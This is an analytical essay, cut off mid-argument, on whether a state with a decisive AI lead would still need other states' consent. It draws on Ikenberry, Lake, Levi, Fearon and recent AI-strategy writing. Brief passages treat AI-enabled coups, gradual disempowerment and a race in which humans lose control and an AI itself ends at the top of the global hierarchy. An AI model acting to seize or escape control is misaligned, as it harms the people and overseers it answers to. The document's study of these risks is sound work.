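# Would a State with a Decisive Lead in AI Still Need Other States' Acquiescence?

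## The bargain between a victor and weaker states, and what a decisive AI lead could change

The United States came out of the Second World War more powerful than any other state. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of institutions that set some limits on its use of that power: the United Nations, the Bretton Woods bodies for international money and lending, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), its military alliance with Western Europe. Scholars of international relations have long asked why a dominant state would accept such limits. One influential answer is that ruling without the cooperation of others would have taken too many resources.

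A state far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) might one day run its armies, factories and police largely with machines. It would then depend less on foreign soldiers, suppliers and officials, and perhaps on foreign goodwill of any kind. Whether it would still need other states' acquiescence, meaning their choice not to resist it, depends on what those states had been providing. States can acquiesce without approving. Their acquiescence counts as consent here when they give it in return for something, such as aid, protection, a voice in decisions or limits on the leader.

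### The victor's bargain

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry developed the cost explanation in a series of books and articles. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2001) describes a state that wins a major war as receiving a windfall of power, which leaves it with three broad choices. It can dominate weaker states, using its strength to prevail in every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they support, which requires calming their fear that it will dominate or abandon them.

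The leader does this by binding itself to rules or institutions that limit its future use of power. The same institutions commit the weaker states to policies the leader likes. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the loss because the constitution restricts what the winner may do with office, and the loser may win next time. Institutions between states can "limit the returns to power" in a similar way, though he finds they hold better among democracies. Outsiders can watch a democracy make its decisions and lobby it, and its commitments are harder to drop.

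Ikenberry's later book, *Liberal Leviathan*, gives three reasons why the stronger party would want this bargain. First, a dominant state would win most contests with weaker ones, but each contest takes time and resources, and states that have agreed to a set of rules need less forcing. Second, restraint makes leadership legitimate, so more states join the order and fewer work against it. Third, power fades, and institutions that outlast the leader's peak can keep producing results it likes. Ikenberry compares building such institutions to buying insurance, and points to ruling parties in new democracies that strengthen the courts when they expect to lose office.

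Weaker states that expect the leader to decline could refuse to commit themselves and hold out for better terms later. Ikenberry thinks they have two reasons to commit early. They get immediate protection from arbitrary treatment by a state that could hurt them badly, and they get better initial terms than the balance of power would give them, because a leader that is investing in the long run takes less at the start than it could.

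Such a bargain is not always possible. The value of the leader's promise of restraint depends on how much harm the leader could do and on whether others believe it can restrain itself. In Ikenberry's example, few governments would give up anything in return for a promise by Chad to bind itself. The leader must also care how the weaker states behave and expect them to keep their commitments. It then has to decide how much of its own freedom of action to give up for more predictable behavior from them.

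These conditions also indicate when restraint would stop. A leader will offer weaker states less when their conduct matters less to it. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, uses this reasoning to explain why the United States bound itself less tightly in East Asia, where it was dominant and wanted less, than in Western Europe. The insurance motive also has a limit. Ikenberry writes that American officials would have an incentive to reduce their commitments to a mutually agreeable order only if they thought their country would be the sole great power forever. In 2005 that was a remote possibility, and he raised it only to set it aside. A large and growing lead in AI could persuade officials that this position would be permanent.

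Ikenberry recalls that the strong version of his theory held that the United States was too entangled in its own institutions to get out of them. In the weaker version, a president could try, but would not want to and would suffer for it. Soon after he published the theory, the George W. Bush administration did try, most visibly by invading Iraq. Ikenberry calls this an extraordinary puzzle for his argument, but adds that the administration may well have suffered for it and that it retreated from its policies in its last years. The strong version looks hard to defend after that. The weaker version remains, but it depends on how much a state loses by breaking out of its institutions, and it may need revising if technology changes that.

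### Governance costs and willing obedience

Rule by consent and rule by force also overlap. *Soft Sells*, The Nation's critical review of Ikenberry's work, points out that the British Empire came to rely on indirect rule through local elites, an arrangement Ikenberry also finds in American-style leadership.

In *Beyond Anarchy*, the political scientist David Lake (2001) ranks security relationships by how much control the weaker state gives up. In an alliance, the weaker state keeps full sovereignty. In a sphere of influence, the dominant state only stops it from making security arrangements with outsiders, as the United States did in Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine. A protectorate gives up control of its foreign and defense policy. In an informal empire, the dominant state also reaches into domestic policy, which is how Lake describes Soviet control of Eastern Europe. In a formal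 empire, the subordinate cannot sign treaties in its own name.

*Entangling Relations* (Lake, 1999) argues that a relationship's place on this scale depends on the gains from pooling resources and effort with a partner, the expected cost of the partner's opportunism, and governance costs. Opportunism is roughly the risk of betrayal. An ally that makes its own policy may stay out of a war it promised to join, or start one that its partner did not want. Governance costs are what the dominant state pays to keep the partner under control, such as through garrisons and payments to local rulers. In *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (1996), Lake argues that as hierarchy increases, the expected cost of opportunism falls and governance costs rise. He illustrates this with the early postwar years, when the United States settled for alliance in Western Europe and the Soviet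 Union chose control in the East.

AI could change at least two of these quantities. Cheap surveillance and automated policing would lower governance costs, which favors empire. But a leader whose machines replace what its partners used to contribute also gains less from pooling, and it has little reason to govern a country from which it wants nothing. So a leader that no longer needed other states' consent might abandon them, as the weaker states in Ikenberry's account fear, rather than conquer them.

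Weaker states often benefit from hierarchy. Lake compared many countries and found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defense, relative to the size of their economies, than states outside them. They appear to trade some sovereignty for protection. A leader therefore wins consent partly by providing security, and one with strong automated forces might be able to do so more cheaply than before.

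Governance costs depend a good deal on whether people obey willingly. Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) studies this within states, using the history of taxation. In Levi's account, rulers have to balance the revenue they try to extract against the compliance of the people they tax. A ruler who relied on force alone would have to find and punish every evader, which is expensive. Much of the obedience governments get is instead what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay, knowing that the state punishes the evaders it catches. They are more willing to pay when they trust the ruler to keep the bargain and expect their neighbors to pay too.

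Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, apply the idea beyond taxes to military enlistment. They add that a government which people regard as legitimate can also expect voluntary help, such as military service and work on community problems. All this concerns rulers and their own citizens, but extending it to relations between states seems reasonable where a leading state wants foreign officials to apply its export rules or foreign police to share what they know, since a reluctant official can do such work badly without openly refusing.

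Automation would affect some parts of Levi's account more than others. If surveillance could find every evader at almost no cost, willing obedience would save a ruler much less. But surveillance alone does not make subjects show initiative or share local knowledge, which they can withhold even while following orders. A ruler could do without these contributions only if machines took over the work itself.

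### Comparing the two prices

Ikenberry, Lake and Levi all weigh ruling by agreement against ruling by force. Most of what they have in common is the idea that a leading state restrains itself when it would give up less by winning consent than by coercing. Winning consent requires concessions and some loss of freedom of action, while coercion requires enforcement and sacrifices cooperation. That lost cooperation includes the future help that Ikenberry's insurance motive is meant to secure, because a state that coerces others while it is strong can expect little help from them when it is weak.

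Suppose, for illustration, that a leading state must give up 12 units of whatever it values to gain other states' consent. Coercing them would take 35 units, 20 for enforcement and 15 in lost cooperation, so the leader seeks consent. If automation cuts enforcement to 3 units and lost cooperation to 4, coercion takes 7 units, less than the 12 needed for consent, and the leader no longer has this reason for restraint.

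| Situation | Price of consent | Enforcement | Lost cooperation | Price of coercion | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 12 | 20 | 15 | 35 | Consent |
| Automation of enforcement only | 12 | 3 | 15 | 18 | Consent |
| Automation of enforcement and the economy | 12 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Coercion |
| The same, after rapid growth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Consent |

The second row shows that robot soldiers and surveillance alone would not make coercion cheaper than bargaining in this example. Lost cooperation by itself costs 15, more than the full cost of consent, so the leader would keep bargaining even if enforcement were free. Coercion becomes cheaper only when the leader can also do without most of what other states supply.

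In the last row the leader has grown rich. Aid and access to its markets, once a serious sacrifice, now cost it the equivalent of 2, down from 12. Coercion has also become cheap, but consent again costs less. The estimate of 2 is too optimistic if weaker states mainly want limits on the leader and care less about its money. Growth makes money and goods easier to give away, but it does not obviously make freedom of action easier to give up, and a state that can do more might value that freedom more highly.

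The comparison also holds only if the leader can win weaker states' consent by promising restraint. They will consent in exchange for that promise only if they believe it, and the stronger the leader becomes, the less they could do if it broke its word. The comparison leaves out motives unrelated to what a state gains from the bargain. Ikenberry himself counts the American political tradition, with its attachment to the rule of law, among the sources of American support for shared rules.

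### What a leader needs, and from whom

A leader may need inputs, forbearance and compliance from other states. Inputs are goods and services, such as computer chips, minerals or the use of a military base. Forbearance means not attacking the leader, and compliance means obeying its rules or orders. Automation could remove the need for one of these without changing the need for the others. For example, a country that learned to make all its own chips would be no safer from a rival's missiles. Similarly, a cheap way of policing foreign cities would not reduce a country's need for imported chips.

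Allies and rivals differ in what they can withhold. Allies mostly provide inputs and compliance with common rules, and a leader can offer them protection, trade and a say in decisions in return. A rival may sell the leader some inputs, but the most important thing it can withhold is forbearance, and in return for that it wants assurance that it will survive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a rival that expects the United States to acquire overwhelming power through AI. Such a rival might be tempted to start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Patell and Guest argue that the United States could make this less likely by showing credibly that it would not use its AI to threaten other countries' survival. They base this on American interests, since a preventive war with a near-equal would probably do the United States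 extreme damage even if it had a good chance of winning.

A leader would therefore have to judge separately whether each kind of acquiescence is worth the concessions needed to get it. It might no longer need its allies' factories but still need its rivals not to attack. It would then have reason to commit itself to restraint toward its rivals, but little reason to do so toward its allies.

The size of the lead determines how far any of these needs would shrink. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Under the definition Patell and Guest use, the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely. A decisive AI advantage is, similarly, a lead in AI large enough to let one state get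 its way against all others combined. No state has one today. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that one is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold.

Bostrom's definition covers what a state can do but doesn't specify the resources it would take. A state that could defeat all others combined would no longer depend on their restraint to survive. It might still find it cheaper to buy some goods than to make them, and easier to win over some populations than to monitor them.

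## The case that a decisive lead would end the need for consent

Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, work for them and warn them of plots. Because those people can refuse or help halfheartedly, rulers have had to give them something in return. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. It argues that advanced AI would remove this dependence, because a leader could replace all of these people with machines loyal to one person.

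Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such replacements in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that a dictator who controlled superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could police the population with millions of robots that would never join a coup. AI systems could assess every citizen for signs of dissent, so the dictator would need few human informers. Robots could also run the factories, and Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth might then reach tens of percent a year.

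Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to decide contests between states. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people while killing between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. The war is an imperfect example of a state that doesn't need others, since the United States fought it from bases in Saudi Arabia and with many partners.

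Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to get from AGI to superintelligence might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly build its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It calls this speculative but plausible.

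### The argument in six premises

Applied to what a leading state needs from other states, the argument runs as follows:

1. A leading state needs at most three things from other states: inputs, forbearance and compliance.
2. Automated industry and research could replace foreign inputs at a cost the leader would accept.
3. Automated forces could protect the leader from any attack, including a nuclear one, so it would no longer need its rivals' forbearance.
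4. Automated surveillance and policing could secure whatever compliance the leader still wanted, for less than it would have to concede to win that compliance by agreement.
5. The leader could keep its lead, so these needs would not return.
6. A leading state limits its own power only because of these needs, and no other motive would take their place.

If the first five premises are true, a state with a decisive AI advantage would not need other states' consent. Those states might still acquiesce, since resistance would be hopeless, but the leader would not have to give them anything in return. The sixth premise is needed only for the further conclusion that the leader would stop restraining itself. Someone could accept the first five and still expect a dominant state to keep promises it could break without serious consequences.

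The argument depends most on premise 3. A leader that cannot replace some foreign product can pay for it, and a leader that cannot easily govern a country can leave it alone, but a leader facing a rival with working nuclear missiles has to either disarm or reassure that rival. Premise 5 also depends partly on premise 3, because a leader that could not disarm its rivals would risk a nuclear war if it tried to shut down their AI programs by force.

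The definition of a decisive AI advantage already includes most of premise 3, so anyone who doubts the premise should also doubt that a state could gain such an advantage.

Military superiority would not secure everything the leading state needs from others, though. It could threaten a country that makes advanced chips, but Levi's research on compliance suggests that frightened engineers might do their jobs badly. For allies that mainly supply goods and skills, premise 2 matters more than military superiority.

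### The parallel with citizens

Part of the argument's appeal comes from a similar argument about how states treat their own people. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel observes that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. He explains the change with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites resist democracy because it would subject them to policies that ordinary people want. Elites give way when they come to fear those policies less, or to fear revolt more.

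Industrialization had both effects. A factory is harder to divide among the poor than a landed estate, so its owner has less reason to worry about redistribution. The owner also gains from public schools because they supply educated workers. Ordinary people also became more dangerous to ignore. City crowds could organize more easily than scattered farmers, mass armies put weapons in the hands of commoners, and unrest did more damage to an economy with long supply chains.

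Garfinkel thinks widespread automation would undo much of this. Elites would fear revolt less if machines could suppress protests, and strikes and draft resistance would lose their force. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy. If most people lived on welfare payments, they might demand much more redistribution, and educating them would no longer make the elite richer. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, though he admits that the theory leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases on its own. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel likewise treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

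Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a coup or sudden takeover, because institutions keep replacing them with more competitive machines. In their view, states serve human interests reasonably well today largely because states cannot function without human participation. They suspect that this dependence matters even more than elections, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a state without it.

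Governments depend on their citizens for tax revenue, for soldiers and police, and for running the legal system, and automation would weaken all three kinds of dependence. A government that taxes its people's earnings has reason to educate them and keep them productive, and it would have less reason to do so if it could tax AI profits instead. Some writers call this danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that badly mistreats the population from which it recruits its army and police also risks being overthrown or abandoned by them, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. The people who write, interpret and enforce the law use their own judgment in doing so. A state that could predict unrest and stop it early would also have less to fear from revolution.

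Competition between states makes the process hard to stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that keep people in charge of defense or economic planning to fall behind those that hand more power to AI. A state might therefore weaken its own citizens' position mainly out of fear of a foreign rival.

A decisive lead might not end the need for consent entirely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. If unrest or regulation slowed that progress, states would need their citizens for longer. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, accepts that robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, but adds that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems even if governments could safely ignore mass protests.

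*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a cyberattack could let an enemy take control of an automated army as well as disable it. A ruler who replaced soldiers with robots would therefore still depend on the people who kept the robots' software secure. There might be few of them, but they would have a great deal of power over the ruler.

### From citizens to foreign states

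Foreign states can do things that citizens cannot. They have armies, and some have nuclear weapons. They control territory, including places where the leading state's suppliers work, and they can build AI of their own. A foreign government can also order its whole military to act at once, whereas citizens who want to resist have to organize while the police watch them.

According to Forethought's note on world government, a private company that developed AGI would be in a weak position against its own government, which could watch it closely and take it over by force. A government project would have no such authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking components to gain access to the leader's AI model. The note considers this pressure less likely to work against a coalition of governments, which would be stronger and might include the entire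 chip supply chain.

Premises 2, 3 and 5 are therefore harder to satisfy abroad than their counterparts are at home. A leader has to replace suppliers it does not control, defeat armies and stay ahead of governments that are trying to copy it. Staying ahead depends partly on economics, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models whether a leading economy could pull away from all the others.

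Premise 6, however, is more plausible abroad than at home. Citizens have some protections, such as courts, elections and officials who regard them as fellow citizens, that would remain for a while after the state stopped needing them. Foreigners have much less protection. They cannot vote out the leading state's government, and its soldiers do not come from their families.

Soldiers who refuse to carry out terrible orders give foreigners some protection, and automation threatens that too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could permit the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that countries might be wise to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. A weaker state has good reason to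 want this but would need some leverage to insist on it.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a medium-sized power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its patron wins the AI race. An ally whose patron won and kept control of its AI would still have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. Forethought has advised medium-sized powers to bargain while the United States still needs their help against China. Their leverage would shrink once the United States had won, unless they had already secured something that it could not take back.

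The foreign and domestic arguments also affect each other. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that if one country became dominant through AI, a group that seized power there could end up controlling the rest of the world. Such a group would no longer face voters or legislators who objected to coercing foreigners. A coup would remove from government many of the motives that might make premise 6 false, such as a public attachment to democracy and law.

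### The dominance doctrine

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or other actor that develops superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work, but not to enable one actor to prevail over all others. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one group.

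On one reconstruction, the dominance doctrine has three steps. First, AI takes over most of the work of AI research, and each generation of systems helps build a better one, so even a small lead keeps growing. Second, the leader applies its AI to industry and to weapons such as drone swarms, cyberweapons and missile defenses, and perhaps gains the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. Third, it uses force, or the threat of force, to shut down every other AI program, which makes its lead permanent.

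This account mostly supports premises 3 and 5. It gives much less support to premise 4, because defeating a country's armed forces does not by itself make its people follow orders. It also assumes that the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they reject this assumption. If they are right, no state would hold the advantage for long. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that the winning state would remain stable, since whoever controlled its AI could seize power from the government.

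Some people hold the doctrine mainly as a forecast. Aschenbrenner thinks it is clear that superintelligence would leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed within a few years. *AGI and World Government* argues only that nobody can rule out progress fast and concentrated enough to turn the first AGI project into a world government.

Aschenbrenner also treats dominance as a goal, provided that a US-led alliance of democracies achieves it. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expressing a similar hope that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes in its reconstruction of the case for racing the possibility that democracies with a decisive advantage would largely leave other states alone, or would use it to spread liberal democracy.

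In Aschenbrenner's own plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence. He proposes this partly to avoid a desperate attack before the American lead is complete. But he intends the promise to hold after that danger has passed, when China could no longer enforce it. He therefore seems to accept something close to premises 3 and 5 while rejecting premise 6, at least for a democratic winner.

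Politicians' enthusiasm for winning is weaker evidence of belief in the doctrine. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A government could want to be first for ordinary commercial and military reasons without expecting to rule the world.

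Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy, but they warn that a race toward that position could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control. If humans lost control, the AI itself might be at the top of the hierarchy. Amadori and colleagues want governments to coordinate against this danger before experts agree on how likely it is. For foreign governments, the worry is that they might not survive, a threat Patell and Guest call "trampling".

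Other experts doubt that the advantage would be decisive or would last. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, premise 3 fails, and a leader would still need its nuclear rivals' restraint however far ahead it was in AI. Rendall and colleagues also cite experts who expect spies to erase any lead. Premise 5 would then fail, and the leader would have reason to want the goodwill of states that might soon catch up.

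## The case that a leading state would go on needing others

Premise 2 holds that automated industry and research could replace foreign inputs at a cost the leader would accept. The main objection is that when one input to production becomes cheap, output depends more on whatever is still scarce. Suppose AI designs a thousand promising drugs a year where chemists used to design ten, but hospitals can test only twenty. The number tested doubles and then stops growing. At that point, another hospital would be worth more than another thousand designs.

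Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, builds a strategy on this idea in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* (2025). By "middle powers" he means most advanced economies other than the United States and China. He thinks they should stop trying to match American models and look for the places in their own economies where cheap intelligence is held back by a shortage of something else. Chatham House, the London research institute, likewise suggests that countries with industrial strengths try to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain.

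### Bottlenecks before and after the model

Some of these shortages come before the AI model in the supply chain. American companies that train and run models depend on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and on minerals, electricity and land. Pham (2026), in *The most important alliances will lead to critical minerals*, expects such supply chains to determine which countries gain an advantage. The United States already acts as if it needs partners to secure these supplies. Its Pax Silica initiative, which covers minerals, chips, computing and models, has 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

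Other shortages arise in using what the model produces. Someone has to test the medicines that AI proposes and build the robots and weapons that it designs. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group, Leicht described a factory that works in a loop with an American model. The model suggests a better way to make a component, the factory tries it, sensors record the result, and the model revises its suggestion. The factory's workers must be skilled enough to change the process at short notice. Leicht thinks such a factory might be almost as hard to build as the model, and that Germany, Japan and South Korea are well placed to have such factories.

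He also makes a military version of the argument. If AI mainly multiplies the effectiveness of existing industry and armed forces, allies can help by contributing more of both. An AI system that tripled the output of every factory would triple the value of an ally's factories to the United States. American industry alone might not be enough, since China is so far ahead in manufacturing. Brookings reports that China accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan.

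### Compute for access

Middle powers also need the leader's AI. Leicht predicts in *Cut Off* (2026) that access to the best models will soon be scarce and selective. His main remedy is a trade he calls "compute for access". A country hosts large data centers where American AI companies can run their models for customers. In return, the companies guarantee its market the same models as the American market. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to deliver about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get such a deal.

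Building abroad attracts the companies mainly because it is faster, but it would also make them less dependent on one country's politics. Local opposition is one risk. The trade publication DCD reported that in September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, voted to pause new applications.

Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the American government, which can bring unrelated disputes into a negotiation. For example, it brought up food safety standards during talks with Britain over a technology agreement. A company with contracts and data centers in an allied country would have its own reasons to lobby Washington against cutting that country off.

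A week before the interview, Washington had shown how quickly it could do so. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on June 12 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

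The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. Leicht called the episode a red herring, because cutting off everyone would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. But a company that could identify its foreign customers would have had to cut them off and could have kept serving Americans.

### The expense of war and the pace of institutions

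A leading state that needed a foreign factory or mine might consider taking it by force. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that war against a capable opponent would remain expensive even for a state with AGI. Armies at war try to be unpredictable, so even an AGI that chose the best strategy available would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the defenders, and the attacking force might have been surrounded if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner.

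Defenders can also spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that simulated the battle accurately could find the best way through, but Weisiger thinks "the cheapest route would still be far from free". He also expects speed to run into limits. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any machine that gave one army a large advantage would become the enemy's main target, so the army using it would need constant replacements. Factory output would then limit what that army's AI could achieve, which gives a leader at war another reason to want allied industry.

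This is a good reason to doubt that the leader could easily defeat strong opponents, but it applies less well to weak ones. Weisiger accepts that AGI would widen the gap between militaries that had absorbed AI and those that had not, although he expects nuclear weapons to go on protecting the states that have them. A leader with highly automated factories could also replace its losses much faster than any army in Ukraine. Even where conquest is too expensive, the leader only has a reason to leave a country alone, not to offer it anything.

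Slow institutional change could keep a leading state dependent on others for longer than its technology would suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that adoption trails invention by decades in safety-critical fields. If a leading state's own companies and agencies changed this slowly, it would go on importing many things that its machines could in principle make.

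Slow domestic institutions do not always make a state depend on others, though. American regulators and hospitals largely determine how long American drug trials take, and goodwill from other governments would not speed them up. Another country would gain leverage here only if it could do something the leading state's institutions could not, such as run reliable trials faster.

Kapoor and colleagues do not treat these delays as permanent either. They criticize people who cite clinical trials as a bottleneck and stop there, and they ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could speed up testing. Similarly, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in the group's first tests of open-ended research, the group expects models to improve quickly and plans to repeat the tests as they do.

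### Whether the need would last

A leading state could escape some kinds of dependence much sooner than others. With enough time and skilled labor, it can copy a foreign factory, and AI might reduce the need for both. A copper deposit is harder to replace because it cannot be moved, though the state may find another seller or a substitute. Leicht acknowledges that American companies may find it more efficient to rebuild a plant in the United States than to work with an outdated one abroad. Reed, who interviewed him, concludes that even under Leicht's strategy the United States would keep more leverage and have an incentive to re-industrialize and cut out its allies.

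Leicht therefore wants middle powers to modernize their factories and make their deals soon. A discussion with him on the podcast High Variance put the time left to act at perhaps a few years rather than decades. His multiplier argument also assumes a close contest, in which the United States is barely ahead of China and needs all the industry it can get. A state with a decisive AI advantage would no longer be in a close contest.

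The best reason to expect that a leading state would go on needing others is comparative advantage, the principle that even a country that is better at everything gains by specializing and buying the rest. Leicht relies on it when he asks why a leader would use its limited computing power to replace an ordinary German service when it could be working on major inventions.

Suppose one of the leader's factories can make either 10 robots or 20 gearboxes in a day, while an ally's factory can make either 1 robot or 10 gearboxes. The leader's factory is better at both. But the leader gives up half a robot for each gearbox it makes, while the ally gives up only a tenth of a robot. Both gain if the leader trades robots for gearboxes at a rate between those two figures, such as 0.3 robots per gearbox.

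Comparative advantage would still exist if the leader's machines got better, but the gains from trade could become very small, and security concerns or the trouble of dealing with foreign regulators could outweigh them. Leicht concedes that he has no good answer to what other economies would sell if cheap and abundant AI ends up doing every job. For a long time before that, the leader would probably keep importing goods it could make itself, because it would gain more by using its resources for other things.

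### Whether useful states would have a say

That trade would give allies an income, but it might not give them much influence. In the gearbox example, the ally sells 10 gearboxes a day for 3 robots. Without the trade it could make only 1 robot a day, so it would lose two-thirds of its income by refusing to sell. The leader would then have to give up 5 robots a day to make the gearboxes itself, 2 more than it pays the ally. If the leader has ten such factories, those 2 robots are about 2 percent of its output. To keep the trade, it would concede at most the value of 2 robots a day, whether in money or in freedom of action.

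The ally's position would be far stronger if the leader's robots needed gearboxes that the leader could not make at all for several years. Refusing to sell them would then stop all of the leader's robot production. Unlike an ordinary export, a chokepoint gives the supplier this power, so a leader would work hard to eliminate it. The dependence most likely to last is therefore on ordinary exports, which give the supplier little to threaten with.

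Even control of a chokepoint may not give a state enough leverage over the leader. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former officials about American pressure on the Netherlands over chipmaking machines and concluded that a supplier has leverage only if the leader cannot easily replace the product, the leader would lose more than the supplier if sales stopped, and the supplier can withstand retaliation for long enough. A close ally could meet the first two conditions and still fail the third, because the leader could retaliate through trade, finance or military protection. Leicht himself told 80,000 Hours that the United States would have "asymmetric leverage", since it could cut off a European country and suffer much less harm in return.

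Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, doubts that allies would even receive a fair income. An economist with experience of competition cases, she mainly asks who would control the combined system once a European factory ran on an American model. She expects "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". An ally that lets an American model learn from its production lines may also be helping the leader do without those lines later. Leicht warns that foreign investors could buy up important factories before their owners understand what they will be worth, and he wants governments to screen such purchases.

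Suppliers could withstand retaliation better in a coalition than alone. *The Future's Not Set*, an essay by guywj, relays Judith Dada's proposal in the *Economist* for a coalition that would combine Dutch, Korean and Japanese strengths in chipmaking with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. But the United States might offer individual members a better deal to stay out.

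It may also try to prevent such groups from forming. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that, as Brookings describes it, would bar Pax Silica signatories from joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it. The draft suggests that Washington wants its allies' compliance enough to consider asking for it in writing, and that it would rather deal with them one at a time.

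In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht argues that a middle power would need its own advanced model to be certain of its independence. He estimates that a coalition could build one for about $500 billion over four years, and that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion. He sets out what each country could contribute but does not expect the project to happen. The coalition would need roughly 3 million advanced chips from Nvidia, an American company, and probably American coding tools to get started. It would have to persuade Washington to allow the chip sale, and its best argument would be that the United States still had to buy chipmaking supplies from the coalition's members.

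## The case that consent matters most before the lead is secure

Until a state's lead in AI is secure, its rivals can attack its data centers, power plants and cities, so it depends heavily on their restraint. This is true even if it would need nothing from them once it dominated them.

The leader would find it hard to bargain for its rivals' forbearance because the two sides would keep their promises at different times. The rivals would hold back now, and the leader would deliver its side of the bargain later, when they could no longer punish it for refusing.

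### War now or trust later

War destroys things, so there is usually some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. The first is that, to get better terms, governments hide how strong they really are and how willing they are to fight. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot prove that it won't.

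Suppose a leader and a rival share something worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20 of that and give the winner the other 80. Today their chances of winning are equal, so each can expect 40 a year from war. Both would do better to keep the peace and take 50 each.

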